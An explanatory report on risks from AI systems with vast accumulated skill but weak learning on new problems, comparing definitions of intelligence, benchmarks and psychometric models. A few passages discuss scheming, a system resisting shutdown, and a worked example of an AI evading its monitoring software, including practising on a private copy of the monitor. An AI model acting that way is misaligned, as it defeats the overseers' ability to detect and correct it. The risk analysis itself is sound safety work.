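# Risks from AI systems with vast accumulated skill but weak learning on new problems

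## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Large language models are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text, and by late 2025 they were passing exams that people study for years to pass. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models mock exams for all three levels of the chartered financial analyst qualification, and six recent models passed every level. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6 percent on Level I. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) got a model to score above the official pass mark on the original questions, under the original scoring rules.

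*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested the next version of Google's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 70 small text games whose rules are not explained. The player sees a short string of characters that changes with each key press, and has to work out both how the game behaves and what counts as winning. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini won 18 games. When it was given a short statement of the rules, with no hints on strategy, it won 69. So the model could play nearly all of the games once it had the rules, but usually failed to work out the rules for itself. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, though the players tended to be people who enjoy puzzles, and some of them needed more than an hour.

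This report supposes that the contrast is stronger and that it lasts. A *skill-heavy system* is an AI system that outperforms people on most existing tasks but adapts poorly to problems unlike those in its training, compared with both people and its own performance on existing tasks. It may still score above zero on new problems. Nobody has built such a system in pure form, and the premise may already be going out of date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the same 70 games, and *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that adding a system for writing out a game's rules raised Opus 5's score from 40.7 to 99.9 out of 100 on a different, public set of unfamiliar games. Even if the gap closes on games, it may remain on other kinds of problems.

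### Two kinds of ability

In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell proposed the names psychologists still use for the two halves of this contrast. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems without relying much on specific prior learning. A person uses it to find the pattern in an abstract puzzle, or to work out the controls of an unlabelled machine. *Human Cognitive Architecture as an Intelligent Natural Information Processing System* connects it closely with working memory, the small store in which people hold and rearrange information while they think.

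*Crystallized intelligence* is ability that rests on accumulated knowledge and practised skill, such as vocabulary, tax law or a surgeon's stitching. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* quotes Cattell's description of these abilities as habits that began in fluid ability but are "no longer requiring insightful perception for their successful operation". Fluid ability levels off in young adulthood and then declines, according to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, while crystallized ability can keep growing for decades.

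In Cattell's description, a person needs fluid ability before they can build up knowledge. Someone who knows a great deal can therefore usually also learn. A language model, however, acquires the results of other people's thinking from text, and it may do so without acquiring the ability to learn. This is why a skill-heavy system is conceivable.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word in a text. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats across all the training text. Later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks.

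Training leaves a mixture in a model's weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that models store some passages word for word, along with statistics about which words follow which and shallow rules of thumb. They also find more general mechanisms: internal *features* that respond to one object under many descriptions and in many languages, and compact *circuits* that compute an answer from a principle. In *grokking*, a network that has apparently only memorised its examples for a long stretch of training abruptly starts to handle unseen ones, typically while its internal workings get simpler. So the fact that a model was trained to predict text doesn't by itself show that it can only repeat text.

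Still, models seem to be more skilled in fields with more text to learn from. Leading models have passed all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and placed near the 90th percentile of human candidates on the Uniform Bar Examination. On the licensing examination for US nuclear reactor operators, an open model scored 51.94 percent at baseline. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) attributes the gap partly to clinical and legal writing being abundant on the web while reactor documentation is not. The open model was also much smaller than the leading ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of available text.

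Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. After that, anything new reaches the model through its *context window*, the text it can take in at once, which can include the user's request, attached documents and a record of the model's own earlier steps. A model can pick up a rule from examples in that text and apply it without any change to its weights. Reasoning models go further by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. Very roughly, then, the crystallized part sits in the weights and the fluid part happens in the context, although the habits of reasoning that a model applies to a new problem are also in the weights.

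### Three things "weak at novelty" can mean

When people say AI systems are weak at learning new things, they may mean any of three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

*Adaptation within a task* means working out unfamiliar rules or goals while doing the task, with the weights unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little of this in the 70 games. Opus 5 showed a good deal, but winning a game did not change its weights. In a new session of the same game, it has to work out the rules again unless the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's memory and tools, has saved notes.

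In that case, Opus 5 lacks *continual learning*, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. A spam filter has it if the operator retrains the filter every night on the messages that users reported that day. Such a filter gets better for years, but it can't work out an unfamiliar trick while processing the message.

*Invention* means producing a new concept or method rather than applying or combining known ones. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules, and its network developed concepts that human players did not have. It could not learn a fourth game from ten minutes of play; its developers would have to train it again. Many people, by contrast, can learn a new board game in an evening but never devise an opening that others would want to copy.

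Because these abilities differ, evidence of one may be weak evidence of another. A model's proof of a new theorem is some evidence about its capacity for invention, but almost none about whether it would improve over six months in an office. *Sample efficiency*, how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, is also separate, since a system might have all three abilities and still need a thousand times more practice than a person.

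All of this concerns *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it meets in use. Training lowers the average error over one population of cases, P. If the cases in use come from another population, Q, a low error on P does not guarantee a low error on Q. How much goes wrong depends on how P and Q differ. Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot with loads of 2 and 10 kilograms. A load of 6 kilograms lies between known cases and will probably cause no trouble, but a load of 40 kilograms lies outside them. The robot may also meet a familiar load and a familiar ramp together for the first time. A change that makes what was the best action a bad one is usually worse than any of these.

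Developers often do not anticipate the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper on a set of games without instructions, describes the classic case of *overfitting*, in which a model absorbs peculiarities of its training examples, does well in development, and does badly after release. The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tried them on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. Someone who had not run the test would have seen both simply as new games and might not have expected such different results.

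### How skill and adaptation might relate

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a related distinction in the 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) In what Ngo calls the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers had to design each appliance that used electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to do tasks it has had little or no specific training for. Ngo's examples were programs that play StarCraft, Dota and Go for the first approach, and the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 for the second. Those models were trained to predict text but also did well at other language tasks.

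Ngo treats these as the ends of a scale, since it is somewhat arbitrary where one task stops and another begins. AlphaZero practised against itself and then played humans with other styles, which could count as the same task or a new one. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo explained that a system can rely on memorised heuristics in a narrow domain, but that long time horizons, varied surroundings or scarce data push it along the scale towards something that can "get more out of less".

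In the report, Ngo also expected the task-based approach to get far wherever data are plentiful, perhaps doing most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics, but to struggle with a job like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its rivals and the government of the day. Nobody can simulate all that, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. Enormous effort might still produce a system trained directly for the job, but Ngo thought AI able to generalise would arrive well before then. If it arrived later instead, the world would have skill-heavy systems, at least for a while.

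Language models have since become hard to place on the scale. Ngo used them as the example of generalisation, but the ARC Prize Foundation now puts them near the other end. In its view, reasoning models can automate work only where the underlying model already covers the domain and answers can be checked exactly during training. This seems a fair description of the commercial successes so far, such as programming. But it looks too strong as a limit on what the models can do, since Opus 5 won most of a set of handmade games, mostly unpublished, with no training on them.

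In 2025, Owen Cotton-Barratt was more interested in how the two abilities strengthen each other. He defines them for machines by how much computation the system uses. Crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs when it can do very little thinking, such as a single pass through its network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement that comes from using its full capacity for thought. If a system scores 40 on a test after a single pass and 90 after long reasoning, the 40 is crystallized and the extra 50 is fluid. These definitions make both abilities measurable, but they depart from the psychologists' meaning, because a model that works through a long but thoroughly familiar calculation is credited with fluid intelligence even though nothing about the problem is new.

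Cotton-Barratt's main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero. Its developers first trained a network on expert human games so that it could quickly suggest good moves. A search procedure then used the network to look ahead and choose better moves than the network could alone. The program played itself this way many times, and the developers retrained the network on the results. The network could then immediately suggest moves that had previously required a search. The thinking done in one round thus produced knowledge that let the search in the next round start from a higher level.

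On this account, language models in early 2025 were close to completing the same loop. Go has a winner and a limited set of moves, but research and business mostly have neither, so it was harder to sort a model's new ideas into good and bad before training on them. Where the loop works, a system with modest fluid ability can keep accumulating skill, and Cotton-Barratt thought it quite plausible that this alone could transform the world. One of the essay's imaginary systems reasons about as well as the models of 2025 but has the knowledge of a civilisation several centuries ahead. Another is far more intelligent than any human but knows nothing discovered after the year 600. The skill-heavy system resembles the first, which could clearly be dangerous despite its ordinary reasoning.

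### Why the answer matters

Many accounts of catastrophic risk assume an AI that can plan its way through situations nobody prepared it for. Ngo's report is about AI systems that become more intelligent than people, pursue goals in conflict with ours and end up in control. It counts planning and flexibility among the properties that make a system goal-directed. *The Problem* cites a danger threshold that Anthropic has associated with models able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. The people trying to shut such a system down would change their methods, so to survive indefinitely it would have to keep responding to moves that were not in any training data. A system with vast skill but weak learning might manage the first week and then get stuck, though it might do a great deal of damage in that week.

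A comparison of a skill-heavy system with one that adapts well should cover failure, meaning how often the system goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions, how badly, and whether anyone notices in time. It should also cover control, meaning whether people can correct the system or switch it off, even when it is *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend while appearing to comply).

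The last is misuse, which needs separate treatment because the argument from weak adaptation may not apply to it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligent AI is that it confers power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. A person with bad intentions can supply some of the adaptation that the machine lacks by noticing that a step has failed, describing the new situation and asking again. The relevant measure is then *uplift*, which is how much the system improves that person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. Being unable to learn continually might hamper a system trying to survive on its own for months but make hardly any difference to someone who needs its help for one afternoon.

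## How definitions of intelligence classify such a system

Researchers disagree about whether to define intelligence by what a system can do or by how well it learns to do it. A system with vast skill but weak learning rates highly under the first definition and poorly under the second. Two people who expect the same behaviour from it could therefore disagree about whether it is intelligent.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose two systems sort customs declarations into those an officer should inspect and those that can pass. *Bulk* sorts 95 percent correctly after training on a billion past declarations, and *Quick* sorts 80 percent correctly after training on a hundred. A customs office that wanted help today would choose Bulk, but it might prefer Quick if the government rewrote the tariff code and only a few hundred declarations existed under the new rules.

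### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists had proposed and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

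The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game or a job. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
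- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum over all the environments.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. Because simple environments get more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations does well on average.

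IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, because that program earns a little reward in almost every environment.

If customs sorting were the only environment and the reward were the share of correct answers, Bulk would beat Quick by 0.95 to 0.80. Suppose we add a simple game that neither system has seen, and its shortest program is 10 bits shorter than the one for customs sorting, so the game counts 1,024 times as much. If Quick earns 0.6 in the game and Bulk earns 0.1, Quick's total is about six times Bulk's. If Bulk had also practised the game and earned 0.95, it would be ahead again. A skill-heavy system could therefore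 rank high or low, depending on how many simple environments its skills cover. Skill in law or medicine would add very little, because those fields take very long programs to describe. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that humans would not score especially well either.

The ranking also depends on when scoring starts. The formula counts reward from the agent's first action, so an untrained copy of Bulk would earn little for a long time, while a trained copy would start near its best. The measure therefore tests how quickly an agent learns from data, as Legg and Hutter point out, but it does not account for how much computing power the agent uses.

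Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Rankings can also change depending on which computer runs the describing programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights are probably the worst part for questions about risk, because a hospital counts for less than a simple game if it takes longer to describe, even though it does not matter less.

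### Efficiency in acquiring a skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making it any better at new problems. A lookup table that matches each situation to the most similar stored one could master any video game, given enough recorded play. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

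Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some chosen range of tasks. With most of the subscripts removed, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

- $T$ is a task, and the *scope* is the range of tasks over which the formula takes an average.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it.
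- $C$ is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course.
- $GD$ is *generalisation difficulty*, from 0 to 1. Take the shortest program that solves the task in use. $GD$ is the share of it that remains unexplained, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
- $P$ stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
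- $E$ is *experience*, the relevant information in the training data that is still new to the system when it arrives, in proportion to the length of the solution. A slow learner can meet the same information as new many times over, so $E$ can exceed 1.

In Chollet's account, generalisation difficulty increases with how much the training solution must change before it works in use. He illustrates this with points on a line. A program is given a point at −0.75 labelled "false" and a point at 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true above zero", but it fails on the next point, which is at −0.1 and labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

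Bulk's score of 95 percent and Quick's score of 80 percent are not directly comparable, because Chollet requires both systems to reach the same level of skill. Suppose that level is 80 percent, Bulk needed 300 million declarations to reach it, both systems have priors of 0.1, the task value is 1 and training always succeeds. Quick's hundred examples give it experience of 0.4 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so its intelligence on this task is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.8. Bulk saw nearly every kind of declaration in training, so its generalisation difficulty is only 0.05, and its slow learning gives it experience of 20. Its intelligence is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 / 20.1, or about 0.002. By this measure, Quick is roughly 400 times as intelligent. Using Bulk's 95 percent score instead of 80, with everything else unchanged, would raise its result by less than a fifth.

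However, a billion examples show inefficiency only if the system needed them. If Bulk had learned everything it needed from its first hundred declarations, the rest would add nothing to $E$.

It is harder to decide what the formula applies to. For Chollet, a finished network is a "skill program", and the intelligence belongs to the process that produced it. A program that records an engineer's solution to a puzzle is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. This distinction works for Deep Blue, but a released language model can pick up new rules from its context window, so it is partly a skill program and partly a learner. One can treat the released model as the learner and count all its training as priors. It then gets almost no credit for familiar tasks and full credit for what it works out on unfamiliar ones. This approach seems more useful here, because people will be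 dealing with the released model.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reach a similar conclusion without a formula in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They describe a calculator as capable because it contains many good methods for arithmetic, even though it cannot recognize similarities between two methods or adapt one into a third. They use "intelligence" for a mathematician's ability to explain more and more with a few basic ideas, often while being poor at arithmetic. On their account, a skill-heavy system would be extremely capable but not very intelligent.

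### Performance compared with people

Other definitions don't depend on how a system got its skill. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Bulk does better than Quick by this definition, and a skill-heavy system could arguably meet it, since most paid work consists of tasks that people already do. Whether it continues to qualify depends on how fast the work changes and how cheaply its developers can retrain it.

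Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that some abilities have no clear economic value, and that a system may be able to do a job which law or custom keeps it from doing. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, propose a grid instead. Its rows give performance:

| Level | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
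| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than all people |

The columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent system may be Superhuman at a few tasks. Bulk and Quick are both narrow, and their levels depend on how they compare with trained customs officers. If the median officer sorts 90 percent correctly, Bulk is at least Competent and Quick is at best Emerging.

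A skill-heavy system is hard to place on this grid. Such a system might reach the 99th percentile on 950 of 1,000 tasks and the 20th percentile on the 50 that involve learning something new. By the count of tasks, it would be a Virtuoso AGI. But Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. If the system fails that requirement, it can only go in the narrow column, with AlphaGo.

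Part of the trouble is that the original grid has only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality too, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their five levels as based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. This scale avoids calling a system with 950 skills narrow, but it would probably rate a skill-heavy system highly because it counts the tasks the agent has mastered and not those it could learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the original grid lacks a fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain tied to the company that wrote them.

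Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), handles the case better. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and *metacognition* (monitoring one's own thinking). Testers would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report a separate result for each faculty, with no overall level. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real settings.

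Such a profile would clearly identify the skill-heavy system by its high results for knowledge and low result for learning. It can also include continual learning, since Burnell and colleagues want systems to retain new skills over time. They acknowledge that good tests of learning are still scarce and that researchers have yet to establish how a low result on one faculty affects practical work. The profile also describes the whole system, including its harness, so a better memory tool could raise the result without any change to the model.

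### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to look for an overall ranking of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there is no neutral way to list and weight the many possible goals and environments. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model with other weights would give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider crystallized and fluid intelligence too different to weigh against each other without an arbitrary choice.

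A single scale of intelligence works well enough for people because human abilities tend to go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman ability with mistakes that few humans would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed people in some areas and fall well below them in others. A skill-heavy system is one example, and the area where it is weak, learning on new problems, is especially important.

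By their argument, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks broad ability, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. An excellent result on one kind of test also doesn't show ability on other kinds.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives practical reasons for the same caution in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. One skill often predicts similar skills in people, but often not in AI systems. Mitchell describes a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed rulers beside the malignant lesions. Its accuracy on the developers' test looked like medical skill. The network could have failed badly in a clinic that placed a ruler beside every lesion, and this could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

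This is a strong case against using one number for all purposes, but it does not rule out a number for a particular purpose. A hospital deciding whether to use a system in its emergency department can base the weights on the cases that arrive there. If one system beats another at everything the hospital does, it is better for that hospital whatever the weights are.

### Does inefficient learning make a system less dangerous?

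The main objection to Chollet's kind of definition is that a system can do harm however inefficiently it acquired its skill. Legg and Hutter defend a version of this view. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

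It is hard to dispute that a skill can do the same harm however efficiently a system learned it. Code that exploits a known flaw in a bank's software does the same damage whether the system that wrote it trained on a hundred examples or a billion. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That seems a reasonable way to settle the argument over the word "intelligence".

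Defenders of Chollet's definition reply that nobody can build the gigantic table. A table covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts needs about a million entries, and one covering 60 needs about a billion billion. Real situations involve far more than 60 facts, so every real system will meet cases that its training did not cover, and its behaviour there will depend on how well it generalises. Learning efficiency is supposed to predict how well it generalises, because a system that needed a million examples to learn each old task will probably not learn a new one from three.

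Efficiency in training is a poor predictor of how an AI system will handle a new problem. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which makes them very inefficient by that standard. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels in games without instructions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its action count leaves out everything that happened before the game began. The action count is a better predictor because training is already over when the system meets a new problem.

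A system can still be unsafe when its failures are well predicted. If it learns slowly, it may keep applying an old habit after conditions have changed, and the habit may be harmful. Burnell and colleagues therefore want separate tests of a system's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

Chollet mentions "risk efficiency", which matters wherever gathering experience is risky for the learner and bears directly on how dangerous a system is. Suppose a system is trying to evade its monitoring software, and each failed attempt has a 1 percent chance of alerting somebody. A system that fails 3 times before it succeeds has about a 97 percent chance of escaping notice, while one that fails 500 times has less than a 1 percent chance. Slow learning no longer offers this protection if the system can practise on a private copy of the monitor, where failures alert nobody.

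### Which definition suits which risk

For misuse, the relevant measure is performance on the particular harmful task. A smuggler who wants to know which declarations will pass inspection would prefer Bulk to Quick and has no reason to care about the billion examples. Chollet's measure would be misleading here because it gives the more useful tool a far lower score.

OpenAI's definition suits questions about jobs and economic power if one adds the cost of retraining when the work changes. Chollet's approach is the best of these for questions about failures in unfamiliar conditions, if one applies it to the released system with its harness and uses problems that resemble the intended use but that the developers have not seen. A high performance level is weak evidence about such failures, as the skin-lesion network shows.

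Loss of control depends on both a system's existing skill and its ability to adapt to new problems. A single total score could hide a dangerous result on either, so it is safer to use a profile of separate scores, like that of Burnell and colleagues, and to test the system's propensities as well.

Regulators may still like the levels defined by Morris and colleagues because they are easy to write into a rule. But a system could be Emerging overall and Superhuman at finding flaws in software, and a rule that applied only to systems rated Expert or above overall would not cover it.

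## What human ability testing shows about machines

Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how people differ in mental ability, and the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence comes from that work. Their tests seem well suited to finding a skill-heavy system, which should score high on knowledge and low on new problems. But some conclusions psychologists draw from the tests depend on how people learn, and machines learn differently.

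### How psychologists separated the abilities

When a few hundred people take a range of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed this to a single general ability. Scores on some tests are more closely related than scores on others. The table gives invented *correlations* among four tests. A correlation is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line. In the matrices test, people choose the shape that completes a pattern.

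| | Vocabulary | General facts | Matrices | Number series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| General facts | 0.72 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Matrices | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Number series | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, but vocabulary correlates most strongly with facts, and matrices with number series. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities, called *factors*, that could produce these correlations. Two factors are enough here. Suppose factor A has a *loading* (strength of connection) of 0.9 on vocabulary and 0.8 on facts, factor B has loadings of 0.8 on matrices and 0.7 on number series, and the correlation between A and B is 0.5. The correlation between vocabulary and facts should then be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the correlation between vocabulary and matrices should be 0.9 ×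 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36. These and the other four predicted correlations match the table. Using five numbers to describe six correlations is only a slight simplification, but twenty tests have 190 correlations, and two factors of this kind could describe them with 21 numbers.

A psychologist, rather than the calculation, names the factors by looking at which tests belong to each one and deciding that one is crystallized ability and another is fluid ability. The factors also describe only the differences among the people who took the tests, so an ability that they all have equally, or all lack, produces no factor, however important it is.

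Cattell reported a test of the split between fluid and crystallized ability in 1963. His former doctoral student John Horn added other broad abilities, such as visual processing. In 1993 John Carroll analysed more than 460 datasets and proposed three layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones above them and general ability at the top. Cattell and Horn did not accept the top layer. Psychologists later merged this work into the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*, which now underlies many intelligence tests. *M3GIA* (2024), an AI benchmark that draws on this model, counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, with good evidence for nine of the broad ones.

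### What a person's knowledge reveals

In Cattell's *investment theory*, people build up knowledge by using the fluid ability they were born with. How much they learn also depends on opportunity. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* describes a later proposal that children from richer homes have more chances to learn and so turn more of their fluid ability into knowledge. Adults invest their time in different subjects, according to *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance*, so a test of school knowledge may miss most of what a diesel mechanic has learned since leaving school.

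The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* cites large studies and meta-analyses in which fluid ability predicts how much students learn. But *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* reports that earlier fluid ability did not significantly predict growth in crystallized ability among 341 German students tested twice, a year apart. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes other studies that found no effect or only the reverse effect, and discusses a rival theory, *mutualism*, in which each ability helps the other grow.

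Under either theory, people who know a lot should usually be good at learning. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the invented example, and both follow a bell curve, people two standard deviations above average in crystallized ability would be, on average, one standard deviation above average in fluid ability. About seven in eight of them would be above average in fluid ability. An employer who hires a trainee for their broad knowledge can therefore reasonably expect the trainee to be able to learn the job.

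Tests of human ability can use what people know to estimate how well they learn, because people have roughly similar amounts of experience to learn from. If two pupils read the same 100 pages and one remembers 40 facts while the other remembers 20, the first is probably the better learner. A third who knows 40 facts after reading 100,000 pages may be a much worse learner than either. A language model is like the third learner, because its developers can keep adding text until it has the knowledge they want. Its knowledge is therefore weak evidence of how well or badly it adapts, so someone has to test adaptation directly.

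### Ten abilities and a total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the model of human abilities into tests for machines. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and divided the rest into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

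| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (percent) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. This kind of reasoning is close to fluid intelligence and includes working out a hidden rule from examples. GPT-4 got no points for it, so by this measure GPT-5's abilities were less skewed toward accumulated skill than GPT-4's.

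Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The example tasks are mundane, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier that day or laying out a balance sheet according to a standard discussed that week. Long-term memory storage is part of continual learning, though remembering an address is much easier than getting better at a job over several months.

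A harness that saves notes could handle the address without changing the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use one strength to hide a weakness. They argue that very long context windows are expensive and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The criticism is fair if the aim is to describe the model, but a safety test should still include the notes.

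A skill-heavy system with full points for eight abilities and none for on-the-spot reasoning or memory storage would score 80 percent overall, far more than GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent and still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, as do Burnell and colleagues. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that their examples are all in English.

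Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average so that weak abilities count for more. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_i$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For two abilities with scores of 80 and 20, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50, when $p$ is 1. The result falls to 40 as $p$ approaches 0 and to 32 when $p$ is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a total of 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent.

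The idea is sensible, since being better at algebra can't make up for retaining nothing from one day to the next. But the figures depend heavily on how the formula handles a zero. A true zero would make the result at $p = 0$ zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16. Replacing it with 1 percent would give about 39.

These totals are also old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its scores from the original table. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that it would do better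 than GPT-5 on reasoning, but doesn't show whether it would remember anything the following week.

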